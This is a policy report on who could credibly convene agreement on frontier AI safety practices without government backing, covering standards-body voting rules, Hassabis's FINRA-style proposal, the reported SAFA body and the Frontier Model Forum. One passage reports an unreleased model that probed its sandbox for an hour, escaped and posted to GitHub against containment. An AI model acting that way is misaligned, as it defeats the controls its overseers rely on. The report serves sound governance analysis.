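# Who Can Credibly Convene Consensus on AI Safety Practices Without Government Backing

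## What convening consensus involves and what government backing adds

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each has written rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and these rules differ between companies. In the United States, where most of these companies are, no public authority has the job of building agreement between them. A private convener could do it instead. A convener is a body that brings the parties together, sets the agenda and the decision rule, and publishes what they agree. Standards organisations have worked this way for decades, in fields that include medical devices and aviation, and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from them.

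### The practices at issue

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules of five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta) with international standards for managing risk. The comparison shows reasonably well where agreement is missing.

Much of the rest depends on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. One example is the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The companies often don't explain why they set a threshold where they did, or how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Tests before release show whether a model has reached a threshold, so developers would have to agree on what triggers a test and what may follow from a bad result: stronger safeguards, a withheld release, or a halt to development.

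Incident reporting is covered less consistently. Microsoft's and Anthropic's rules provide for it, but the general risk standards have no explicit provision for it. Internal controls determine who inside a company can delay a release. Anthropic gives much of this authority to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether certain safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a board committee.

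The last practice is external auditing, in which outside organisations check a company's claims or controls against a stated standard. Developers mention outside experts and third-party tests, but they differ on when outsiders are brought in and how much they may do. Someone also has to decide which auditors are competent and independent, which is called accreditation.

### What counts as consensus

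The international standards bodies ISO and IEC, the latter covering electrical matters, define consensus in their joint rulebook as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" (ISO/IEC, 2026). Opposition prevents consensus only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned, and unanimity is not necessary. Nottingham, comparing definitions of consensus, finds the same formula in EU Regulation 1025/2012. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025), which accredits private standards writers in the United States, requires more than a simple majority and an effort to resolve every objection.

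To see the difference, suppose a fifteen-member body votes on a draft rule requiring developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time. Five members come from developers, five from companies that use the models, and five from universities and public-interest groups. Nine vote yes, four vote no and two abstain.

| Decision rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all members | 9 of 15 | Passes |
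| Unanimity | 4 against | Fails |
| ANSI's example rule: most members take part, and at least two-thirds of the yes and no votes are yes | 15 of 15 take part; 9 of 13 is 69% | Passes |
| ISO/IEC rule: at least two-thirds yes, and no more than a quarter no | 9 of 13 is 69%; 4 of 13 is 31% | Fails |

Voters in ISO and IEC are national bodies, one for each country, so the table uses only their vote-counting rules. ISO and IEC also discard no votes submitted without technical comments. If one of the four objectors had given no technical comments, the count would be nine to three, exactly a quarter against, and the draft would pass.

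The arithmetic does not distinguish four scattered complaints from the same complaint made by four of the five university and public-interest members, which is more serious. Under the ISO/IEC rules, committee leaders have to weigh this difference before a draft goes to the ballot. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but the draft can go ahead even if they fail.

Now suppose all five developers vote no and the other ten vote yes. Ten of fifteen is exactly two-thirds, so the draft passes under ANSI's example rule. The procedure was sound, but the standard is voluntary, so the five developers who rejected it may all decline to adopt it.

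The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, avoids votes. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains its practice of "rough consensus", in which the group must address every objection but need not give way to it. He advises chairs to ask who cannot live with a proposal rather than who likes it. One stubborn person cannot stop the work, but a majority cannot simply outvote a sound technical objection. A group may therefore reach rough consensus with five people in favour and a hundred against, or fall short of it with a hundred in favour and five against. Resnick also warns of false agreement, where tired objectors give up, or where two camps each stop objecting to the other's flawed proposal and both proposals are accepted.

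All of this depends heavily on the chair's judgement, which participants can appeal. It also helps that engineers can build a disputed design and see whether it runs, but there is no similarly easy test for a capability threshold.

### A convener's work, from membership to revision

A convener begins by choosing members. ANSI requires the bodies it accredits to admit anyone with a direct and material interest, and to consider at least three categories of voter: producers, users and a general interest. Its customary balance rule for safety standards limits any one interest group to one-third of the votes or seats. Sorting members into these groups takes judgment. A cloud company that invests in a developer and also sells that developer's models to customers, for example, could plausibly count as a producer or as a user. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards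 Development Organizations*, found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that practice sometimes varies dramatically between organisations.

The next step is setting the agenda. A proposal for new work in ISO or IEC normally goes to a twelve-week ballot. It needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and usually at least four or five of them must also commit to sending experts, which screens out projects that members favour but do not intend to work on. In the United States, ANSI requires its standards developers to announce new projects publicly, and outsiders have 30 days to object that a project duplicates or conflicts with an existing standard.

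A small group of experts under a project leader writes the draft. In ISO and IEC, the committee circulates it for at least eight weeks and must respond to every comment. Once the chair finds consensus, the national bodies vote for twelve weeks, and a draft that still needs technical changes usually goes to a final six-week vote. The normal periods for voting and comment total 38 weeks, not including the time spent writing.

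A member that thinks a decision broke the rules or harmed a public interest such as safety has eight weeks to appeal to the next level up. Work on the draft continues in the meantime. ANSI requires only a right to procedural appeals, but whether a technical issue got a fair hearing counts as procedural. The IETF always accepts a technical error as a ground for appeal.

ISO and IEC earn money by selling their standards, so most of the texts are behind a paywall. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) treats this as a drawback for anyone who regards safety standards as a public good.

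Revision is the part of convening consensus that suits frontier AI worst. ANSI's ordinary schedule calls for a review within five years, and ISO and IEC allow the same interval for a first edition, though committees may start earlier. ISO and IEC can move faster by issuing a "Publicly Available Specification", which needs only a simple majority and lasts at most six years. In special circumstances, an ANSI-accredited body can pass a provisional standard after a two-week ballot, and it lapses within two years. This saves time because the body need not try to resolve comments on the standard or hear appeals over issuing it, but those steps are part of what distinguishes consensus from a plain vote.

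### Four kinds of body

Different kinds of organisation could do this work. A standards organisation, such as ISO or IEC, writes voluntary standards by a published procedure open to a defined membership. An industry association represents its member companies. The nearest example is the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers that publishes technical reports on safety. A self-regulatory organisation has more power because an industry uses it to write and enforce rules for its own members, as US brokerage firms do with FINRA. It may operate with or without a public regulator above it.

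Expert or mixed coalitions are harder to define because they have no standard form. They bring together researchers, public-interest groups and sometimes companies to work on a problem. One might include people like the 23 who wrote the memo by Ziosi and colleagues, who came from universities, safety non-profits, Canada's national standards council and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. However, a shared memo falls far short of a binding agreement between competitors.

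### Legitimacy and capture

Legitimacy is acceptance that a body has the right to set standards. People may grant it because of who takes part, how the body decides, or how well its earlier standards worked. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. The experts credited the big international organisations with broad representation, robust processes and a record of standards that mattered, but reported that companies rarely adopt those organisations' AI standards. The interviews centred on fairness in language models, so they are only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, but they still suggest that companies may not adopt standards from a body that experts respect.

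Broad participation also has drawbacks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates three possible groupings of countries for legitimacy, speed of response and expertise. The globally inclusive grouping scores high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise, while a small group of like-minded countries scores the opposite on all three. These ratings are a policy brief's judgements, not measurements, but it is clear that more participants means more objections to answer.

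A body is captured when the firms whose conduct it exists to govern, or the strongest of them, control its decisions. ANSI forbids something close to this, called dominance, which covers "superior leverage, strength, or representation" that prevents fair consideration of other views. Representation is easier to police than leverage because anyone can count seats. A developer may steer even a balanced committee if it alone holds the test data, or if it can spare ten engineers for drafting when a university can spare one. ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an interested party complains in writing.

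### What a government can add

Government backing can take five forms, and a body may have some without the others.

The most obvious thing government backing adds is authority. As Roberts and Ziosi explain, a legislature can make a private standard obligatory by referring to it in a law. The European Union is taking a softer approach with its AI Act, under which a company that follows the official European standards will be presumed to comply with the law. In Circular A-119, OMB (2020), the White House budget office, similarly directs US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and purchasing instead of standards the government writes for itself, unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

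Public review means officials examine a body's rules or conduct. OMB asks agencies for a light form of review, in which they consider how far a standards body was open and balanced, offered due process and a right of appeal, and worked by consensus. Review would be much heavier if a regulator had to approve each rule before it took effect.

When funding is compulsory, firms pay even if they dislike the decisions. ISO and IEC get their money from national members' dues and from sales. A body that relies on voluntary payments from a few rich companies risks losing much of its funding if one of them stops paying.

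Legal protection matters because competitors who agree on how they will do business risk breaking competition law. Contreras (2019) describes a 2004 US statute that spares standards organisations from "per se" liability, the rule under which courts condemn certain agreements without asking whether they did any harm. To qualify, a group must have the same five attributes that OMB lists, not just call itself a standards organisation. When AMTSO, which sets standards for testing anti-malware software, relied on the statute in a lawsuit, the Justice Department intervened in June 2019 to argue that whether AMTSO was a standards organisation under the statute was an open question of fact.

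Penalties are the fifth form. A state can fine a company or bar it from a market, while a private body can expel a member, publish its failures or withdraw a certificate. These private penalties hurt a company only if customers, insurers or investors care about them.

Private standards bodies are therefore not entirely separate from government. Baron and colleagues trace the procedural habits of standards organisations partly to competition, trade and purchasing law, so even a body with no official mandate may have shaped its rules to satisfy governments. A new AI body in the United States could seek the benefits of Circular A-119 and the 2004 statute without new legislation if it accepted their requirements for openness and balance, but neither would give it the power to punish anyone.

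### Why 2026, and four answers

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, at a time of rising public fear about AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the three had first wanted US federal oversight, but that plan stalled. They went ahead with their own body, tentatively named SAFA, which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* expected by early 2027. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, noted reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

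Some people think AI companies should convene the discussions, because they know the systems and can change a rule as fast as the technology changes. Others favour established standards organisations, whose procedures already give outsiders a vote and a right of appeal. A third group prefers independent experts, alone or in a coalition with companies and public-interest groups, because people with no model to sell can be franker about danger. A fourth group thinks none of these conveners will be credible without government backing, because a company that dislikes a private rule can ignore it or leave the organisation that made it.

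Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether members keep to a rule when no one can punish them and whether a balance rule holds once one firm has most of the knowledge. When objectors will not give way, someone has to decide, and it is unclear whether companies would accept that decision from a body they do not control. Views also differ over funding, because a convener or an auditor that depends on developers' fees may find it hard to fail one of them. The answers could also vary with the practice. Adopting a common form for incident reports takes little effort, while a capability threshold that delays a release by three months could make a company lose its lead.

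## The case for a body run by the frontier AI companies

The argument for a body run by the frontier companies is that they are knowledgeable, can move quickly, and are more likely to follow rules they wrote themselves. Most of those who made this argument in 2026, including the heads of the companies, originally wanted the US government to supervise the body.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the best-known plan in July 2026 as *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a US standards body under federal oversight, modeled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would have to attract top technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests.

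The body would choose benchmarks and count any model above certain scores as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the danger became serious enough.

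"Run by the companies" describes this plan only loosely. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He imagined winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, serving alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. In his essay, he says only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, without specifying how many.

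*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, preferred it to direct government regulation. All three were reacting to a federally supervised body, so their praise is weak evidence of support for a private one.

### Knowledge, speed and compliance

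The argument from knowledge is strongest for problems that appear before a model's release. Kahn recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that it was testing in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions, one of which was to post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then broke out and posted the result. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of risk, so the company paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards. An outside body could hardly have written a rule about this without OpenAI's help, since only OpenAI had the model and the records of what it did. But outsiders learned of the incident only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

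Some critics accept that the companies know most. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, concedes that deep technical expertise is inside the companies, although ARI does not want developers alone to set the standards. Hassabis seems to regard the companies' advantage as temporary. They would help write the tests at first, but he wants the body to develop secret tests later, because developers can tune their models to do well on tests they have seen. The staff for this would be expensive. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026), who had proposed a federally supervised body of this kind in April, puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year.

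The argument from speed is based on how fast the risks are changing. Hassabis told Axios that open-source models could have dangerous cyber capabilities, and graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months. He wanted the new body to be working by the end of 2026 and to update its tests about every three months. ISO and IEC normally take 38 weeks for comments and votes, which would be too slow for that schedule.

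Government action had also been erratic. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure for doing so. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". An industry body with published tests would at least tell developers in advance what they had to do.

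Compliance is the weakest part of the case. The argument is that a company will comply with a rule it helped write because it will find the rule workable and know that its rivals face the same burden. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a version of this argument about European rules, saying that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could prevent a competitive "race to the bottom". If every company spends 30 days on testing, none loses ground to the others. Thomas adds that companies want their rivals scrutinised, so for any given standard some member will gain from enforcing it.

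However, a company that skips the 30 days while its rivals comply gains a month on them, whether or not it helped write the rule. ARI also points out that over the past year developers have backslid on safety commitments and allegedly reinterpreted requirements, even though they had written these rules themselves. Thomas expects that a self-regulatory body under no pressure would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop, so he wants a government supervisor that can demand new rules by a deadline and write them itself if the body fails to.

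### How a federal plan became a private one

In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's appeared on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on AI. Google's proposed a body called "FARO", with a structure borrowed from FINRA.

The companies differed on how much power the government should have. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis's plan would begin with voluntary tests, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the FAA, the US aviation regulator, with the power from the start to block a model's release.

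For a few weeks the government seemed likely to act. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also oversees FINRA. But Stan reported that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

李 gives a fuller account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Information's unnamed sources attribute the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. They also say the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. If that is right, SAFA would be a private body formed partly in response to a government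 request, and its founders may hope officials will take up its standards later.

OpenAI stated its position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Chris Lehane, who leads the company's global affairs, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and promised work on voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". He wrote that these standards would complement mandatory federal rules, which he urged Congress to pass before it adjourned.

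The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, also relying on unnamed people, says that the private talks began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

### SAFA as reported

When OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together, it traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. The name, functions, possible leaders and target of launching by early 2027 come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information later that month. The main public accounts of SAFA all date from September 2026, so the plan may have changed since.

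According to 李's summary, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. It would also work out how companies should implement the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, an article in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報, describes the standards as voluntary. The plan keeps much of what Hassabis proposed but drops the parts that depended on a government.

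| | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Testing before release | The body tests models, with federal agencies for national security risks | Outside testers, with SAFA's support; SAFA may also test models itself |
| Force of the standards | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Voluntary |
| Auditors | The body encourages a market of outside auditors | SAFA sets their qualifications |
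| Who decides which models count as frontier | The body | SAFA |
| Penalty for failing | No US release, once the tests are mandatory | Not set out |

The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They include Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Another is Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. The companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) from 金融界, another Chinese financial site. 李 cautions that the group had not formally approached everyone on the list.

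The names come from both parties, which suggests that the founders want SAFA to survive a change of government. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the AI research non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This might not matter much for technical advice, but critics could reasonably question his independence when SAFA judges an OpenAI model.

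The founders have not settled how SAFA would work with CAISI. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests, and they want to supplement the ones it already runs. CAISI also lost its director, who resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn. It is unclear whose result would count if both bodies tested a model and disagreed.

The auditing work could also overlap with state law. In September, OpenAI endorsed AB 1405, a California bill that would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. SAFA would do a similar job privately.

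The September accounts also don't explain how a company would join SAFA, what vote it would have, or what would happen if it ignored a standard. These choices matter more than the list of functions, because the body could issue the same rules on incident reporting whether three companies controlled it or held a minority of the votes.

### The Frontier Model Forum's record

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its record is probably the best evidence of what frontier companies agree to when no one compels them. A person who took part in the Forum's work, cited by 李, doubted that such bodies solve the problem of governing AI, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry.

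The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by its member companies. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists a board of six, all from member companies, with one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the six work on policy or public affairs. When the Forum began, it planned an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the annual report lists no such board.

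By August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's home page named only the four founders. It is unclear whether Amazon and Meta have left or the Forum just stopped listing them there. If they did leave, that would show how easily a large developer can leave a voluntary body.

The Forum is also small. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. At Thomas's estimate of an engineer's pay, the larger sum would pay for three engineers and no computing power, far less than the "substantial" funding that Hassabis had in mind. The companies and several philanthropic donors have put more into the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that the Forum now manages. A shared rule on biological risk would need tests like the Virology Capabilities Test, which the fund supported with a grant. The test uses 322 questions to measure how well a model can help with practical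 problems in virus research.

In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, such as ways of bypassing a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum's mandate is to share such information with governments and civil society too, but the agreement is only between its members. The annual report doesn't make clear whether members must report problems or may choose to.

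The Forum has gone furthest on biological risk, where it consulted biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies. A paper from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those companies should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. Publishing lets outsiders check a company's claims, but it can also spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. The Forum presented the tiers as its members' preliminary thinking.

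A second paper, from May 2025, describes an "emerging industry consensus" on a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". It also gives initial guidance on how to tell when a model has reached that point. This is a real but modest achievement. Agreement on thresholds is what the companies' separate safety rules most clearly lack, but the word "may" leaves each company to decide whether crossing this one changes anything. The paper also appeared almost two years after the Forum's founding, which weakens the claim that companies can agree as fast as the technology moves.

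The Forum also has little power over its members. To join, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to build or deploy frontier models, a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute. The Forum could reject applicants on these criteria, but its annual report describes no audits of members and no penalties. The Forum describes its technical report on testing for dangerous capabilities as a "snapshot of current practices". The companies have shown that they can agree on terms, share warnings and pay for research together, but none of this required a company to hold back a model it wanted to sell.

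### Open-weight and smaller developers

The sharpest public attack on the plan came from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere. He accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect.

Open-weight developers have particular reason to worry. They publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Some rules that sound neutral would suit closed models much better. Lehane wants industry standards to start with monitoring how models behave, and Hassabis wants developers to help fix serious vulnerabilities after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do both. An open-weight developer can monitor its model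 before release, but afterward it can neither see what others do with their copies nor recall those copies.

Cost is a simpler problem. A long series of safety tests might be a trivial expense for Google but a serious one for a start-up.

Hassabis and Lehane both reply that duties would apply only above a capability threshold. Hassabis would exempt models below it, such as those from start-ups and universities, and treat open and closed models alike above it. Any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model, and he expects the label to carry prestige. Lehane would confine the duties to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. He argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed and are not at the frontier. SAFA would reportedly work similarly, leaving Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of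 assessments unless their models reached the threshold.

This answers the worry about cost for most small developers today, but whether it keeps working depends on how the threshold changes. Suppose the threshold starts at a score of 80, when the best closed model scores 90 and an open model scores 70, so the open model is exempt. A year later, the closed model scores 110 and the open one 85. If the threshold is still 80, the open model's developer now has all the duties of a frontier lab, including any it cannot carry out. If the body has raised the threshold to 100, the open model stays exempt, even though its score would have required testing a year earlier.

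Hassabis wants regular updates that keep pace with AI capabilities, which sounds more like a rising threshold. But he also warns that open models could soon have the most dangerous capabilities, and a threshold that rises with the leading models could miss them. A threshold tied to a specific danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, would cover them, but the exemption for open models would probably not last.

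The reply also leaves open who should set the threshold. Thomas warns that incumbents have an interest in setting it to their own advantage, because it determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules. He would have the government supervisor set it and would admit start-ups that develop new models as members. SAFA would have no such supervisor and would set the threshold itself.

SAFA's standards would be voluntary, so it could not stop Cohere or Meta from releasing a model or directly shut them out of the market. They could be shut out later if large customers started to insist on SAFA's approval or a government wrote its standards into law. Until then, the standards could instead put the founders at a disadvantage. Hassabis wanted the rules to cover frontier models from any country, but that depends on the power to keep a model out of the US market. Without that power, a foreign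 developer could ignore SAFA and release a competing model while SAFA's members were still waiting for their test results.

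## The case for established standards organisations

ISO and IEC have long had published rules on who may join, who votes and how a member can appeal, all of which SAFA's founders still have to decide. They also have a joint committee on artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which has met since 2018. Work on a standard for frontier AI could start there without a new body.

### What an existing body offers

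Fixed rules are most useful to those who expect to lose. Only national bodies vote in ISO and IEC, so Cohere, whose chief executive called the American labs' plan a cartel, would have no vote, but neither would Google or OpenAI. Cohere could take its case to Canada's national body, whose vote counts as much as that of the United States.

SC 42's membership is also much wider than three American companies. It has 45 participating countries, which vote on its drafts, and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi. A Chinese expert, Ning Sun, heads one of its five main working groups, according to a list of officers from its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that China's national guidelines called for the country to take part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. Chinese developers may be more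 willing to follow a standard that their own country helped write than one from SAFA.

A new body would find it harder to match the recognition that established organisations have in trade. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist. A government that wrote an ISO test into law could more easily defend that law against complaints that it was a disguised trade barrier. The rules have broad exceptions, though, and Roberts and Ziosi note that countries' standards diverge in practice.

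Purchasing requirements are a weaker way to get frontier AI developers to adopt standards than they seem. US agencies already have instructions to prefer voluntary consensus standards, and in some industries a few big buyers make their suppliers get certified. But frontier developers sell to nearly every sector, so no single customer has that kind of power over them.

The openness also has limits. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public information about who proposes and drafts standards. Their interviewees said that rich countries send large, active delegations, while members from the Global South often abstain. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

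### From proposal to publication

A full international standard goes through the following stages under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules. Some details may differ for SC 42 standards because its parent committee has had its own supplement to these rules.

| Stage | What happens | Normal time | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee studies whether a subject is ready | Up to 24 months | Committee decision |
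| Proposal | Participating members vote on starting a project | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting, and usually four or five that commit experts |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | The chair's judgement that there is consensus; in doubtful cases a two-thirds vote may be enough |
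| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote again, if the text has changed technically | 6 weeks | Same as for enquiry |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks | None |

Drafting and answering comments take most of the time. Roberts and Ziosi say projects usually last 18, 24 or 36 months. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months is automatically cancelled, unless the committee has obtained its one extension of up to 12 months.

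A draft must pass two tests in the enquiry vote. Suppose SC 42 sends out a draft on testing models before release. Of its 45 participating members, 30 vote yes, 10 vote no and 5 abstain. Abstentions don't count, so 30 of 40 votes, or 75%, are in favour, and the draft passes the first test. Twelve countries outside the committee also vote, seven for and five against. Across both groups, 15 of 52 votes, or 29%, are negative, and the draft fails the second test.

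Countries that did none of the work can therefore block a standard, as long as they give technical reasons for voting no.

The committee can revise a failed draft and vote again, or turn it into a Technical Specification, a less ambitious document for subjects still under development. A Technical Specification needs only two-thirds of the participating members' votes, so the same 30 to 10 result would be enough.

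### SC 42 and ISO/IEC 42001

The iTeh standards catalogue lists 45 published standards from the committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, including a vocabulary of AI terms, guidance on risk management and methods for assessing how robust neural networks are. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the AI risk management standards predate general-purpose AI, which makes them harder to apply to frontier models.

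The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying it in April 2020 and approved the project plan in October 2020. The standard came out in December 2023, more than four years after the advisory group began and a year after the release of ChatGPT.

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. Under 42001, a company adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it does these things. SC 42 has also worked on a companion standard for certifiers, which overlaps with SAFA's reported plan to set qualifications for auditors.

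None of this sets a limit on a model's capabilities. Two developers might have models that each complete 45% of the steps in a test of biological weapons knowledge. If the first developer's policy is to withhold any model that scores above 30%, and the second's is to withhold any model that scores above 60%, only the second would release its model. Both could still hold the same certificate, because both wrote down a rule, followed it and kept records.

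Certifying the company does have one practical advantage, because a company's procedures change more slowly than its models. Developers update their models constantly, and some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees worried that a certificate for a particular model might soon lose its value. Anthropic is among the early users of 42001, an exception to the generally low uptake of international AI standards.

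A process standard could also demand much more than 42001 does without setting a numerical threshold. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards make developers justify their thresholds, connect them to the severity and likelihood of harm, and specify in advance what a bad result can trigger. The two developers above would then have to explain why one stops at 30% and the other at 60%. They might still disagree, but an auditor could see whether either had a reason for its threshold.

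ISO and IEC would struggle to set the threshold themselves. Their committees settle disagreements on technical grounds, but how much risk the public should bear is partly a question of values. One interviewee gave an example from fairness, where a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to apply in the UK. Under ISO/IEC rules, a project should also not go ahead as an international standard if no globally relevant solution is feasible. A standard may include options for different markets, but separate American and Chinese thresholds would not be much of a shared limit.

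*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reaches a similar view through a different argument. It suggests that safety thresholds suit a small group of like-minded countries, while plans for responding to incidents suit a group that includes both the United States and China. SC 42, whose membership is much broader, would then be poorly placed to set capability limits.

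### IEEE and MLCommons

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, develops them through two kinds of project. Engineers and other experts vote on their own behalf in "individual" projects, while organisations such as companies and universities have one vote each in "entity" projects.

Whether an IEEE working group has individual or entity membership affects who has influence. A developer that sends ten engineers to an individual group may bring ten votes, although IEEE's rules on balance are meant to stop any one interest from dominating. In an entity group the ten engineers share one vote, but a researcher without an organisation has none. IEEE lists P3395 as an individual project, which should make it easier for outside safety researchers to join. The project deals with safeguards and controls for AI models and covers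 malicious use. IEEE is less international than ISO, however, because a disproportionate share of its participants are American.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, works at a more detailed level, building benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring method) for the performance and safety of AI systems. Roberts and Ziosi group it with the Frontier Model Forum and government AI safety institutes as bodies that tend to move faster than traditional standards organisations and work more closely with AI companies.

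A benchmark can complement an ISO standard. The standard might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to name the person who decides what happens next, while the benchmark would supply the test questions and scoring. MLCommons already has a formal liaison with SC 42, so it can comment on drafts and propose new work but cannot vote. ISO does not list the Frontier Model Forum among SC 42's liaison organisations.

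### Speed, expertise and Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act has tested how quickly standards organisations can work. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are responsible for writing standards to support the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission requested these standards in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the two organisations missed. Companies therefore faced legal duties without the standards meant to explain how to meet them.

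The EU eventually postponed the duties instead. A 2026 regulation pushed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

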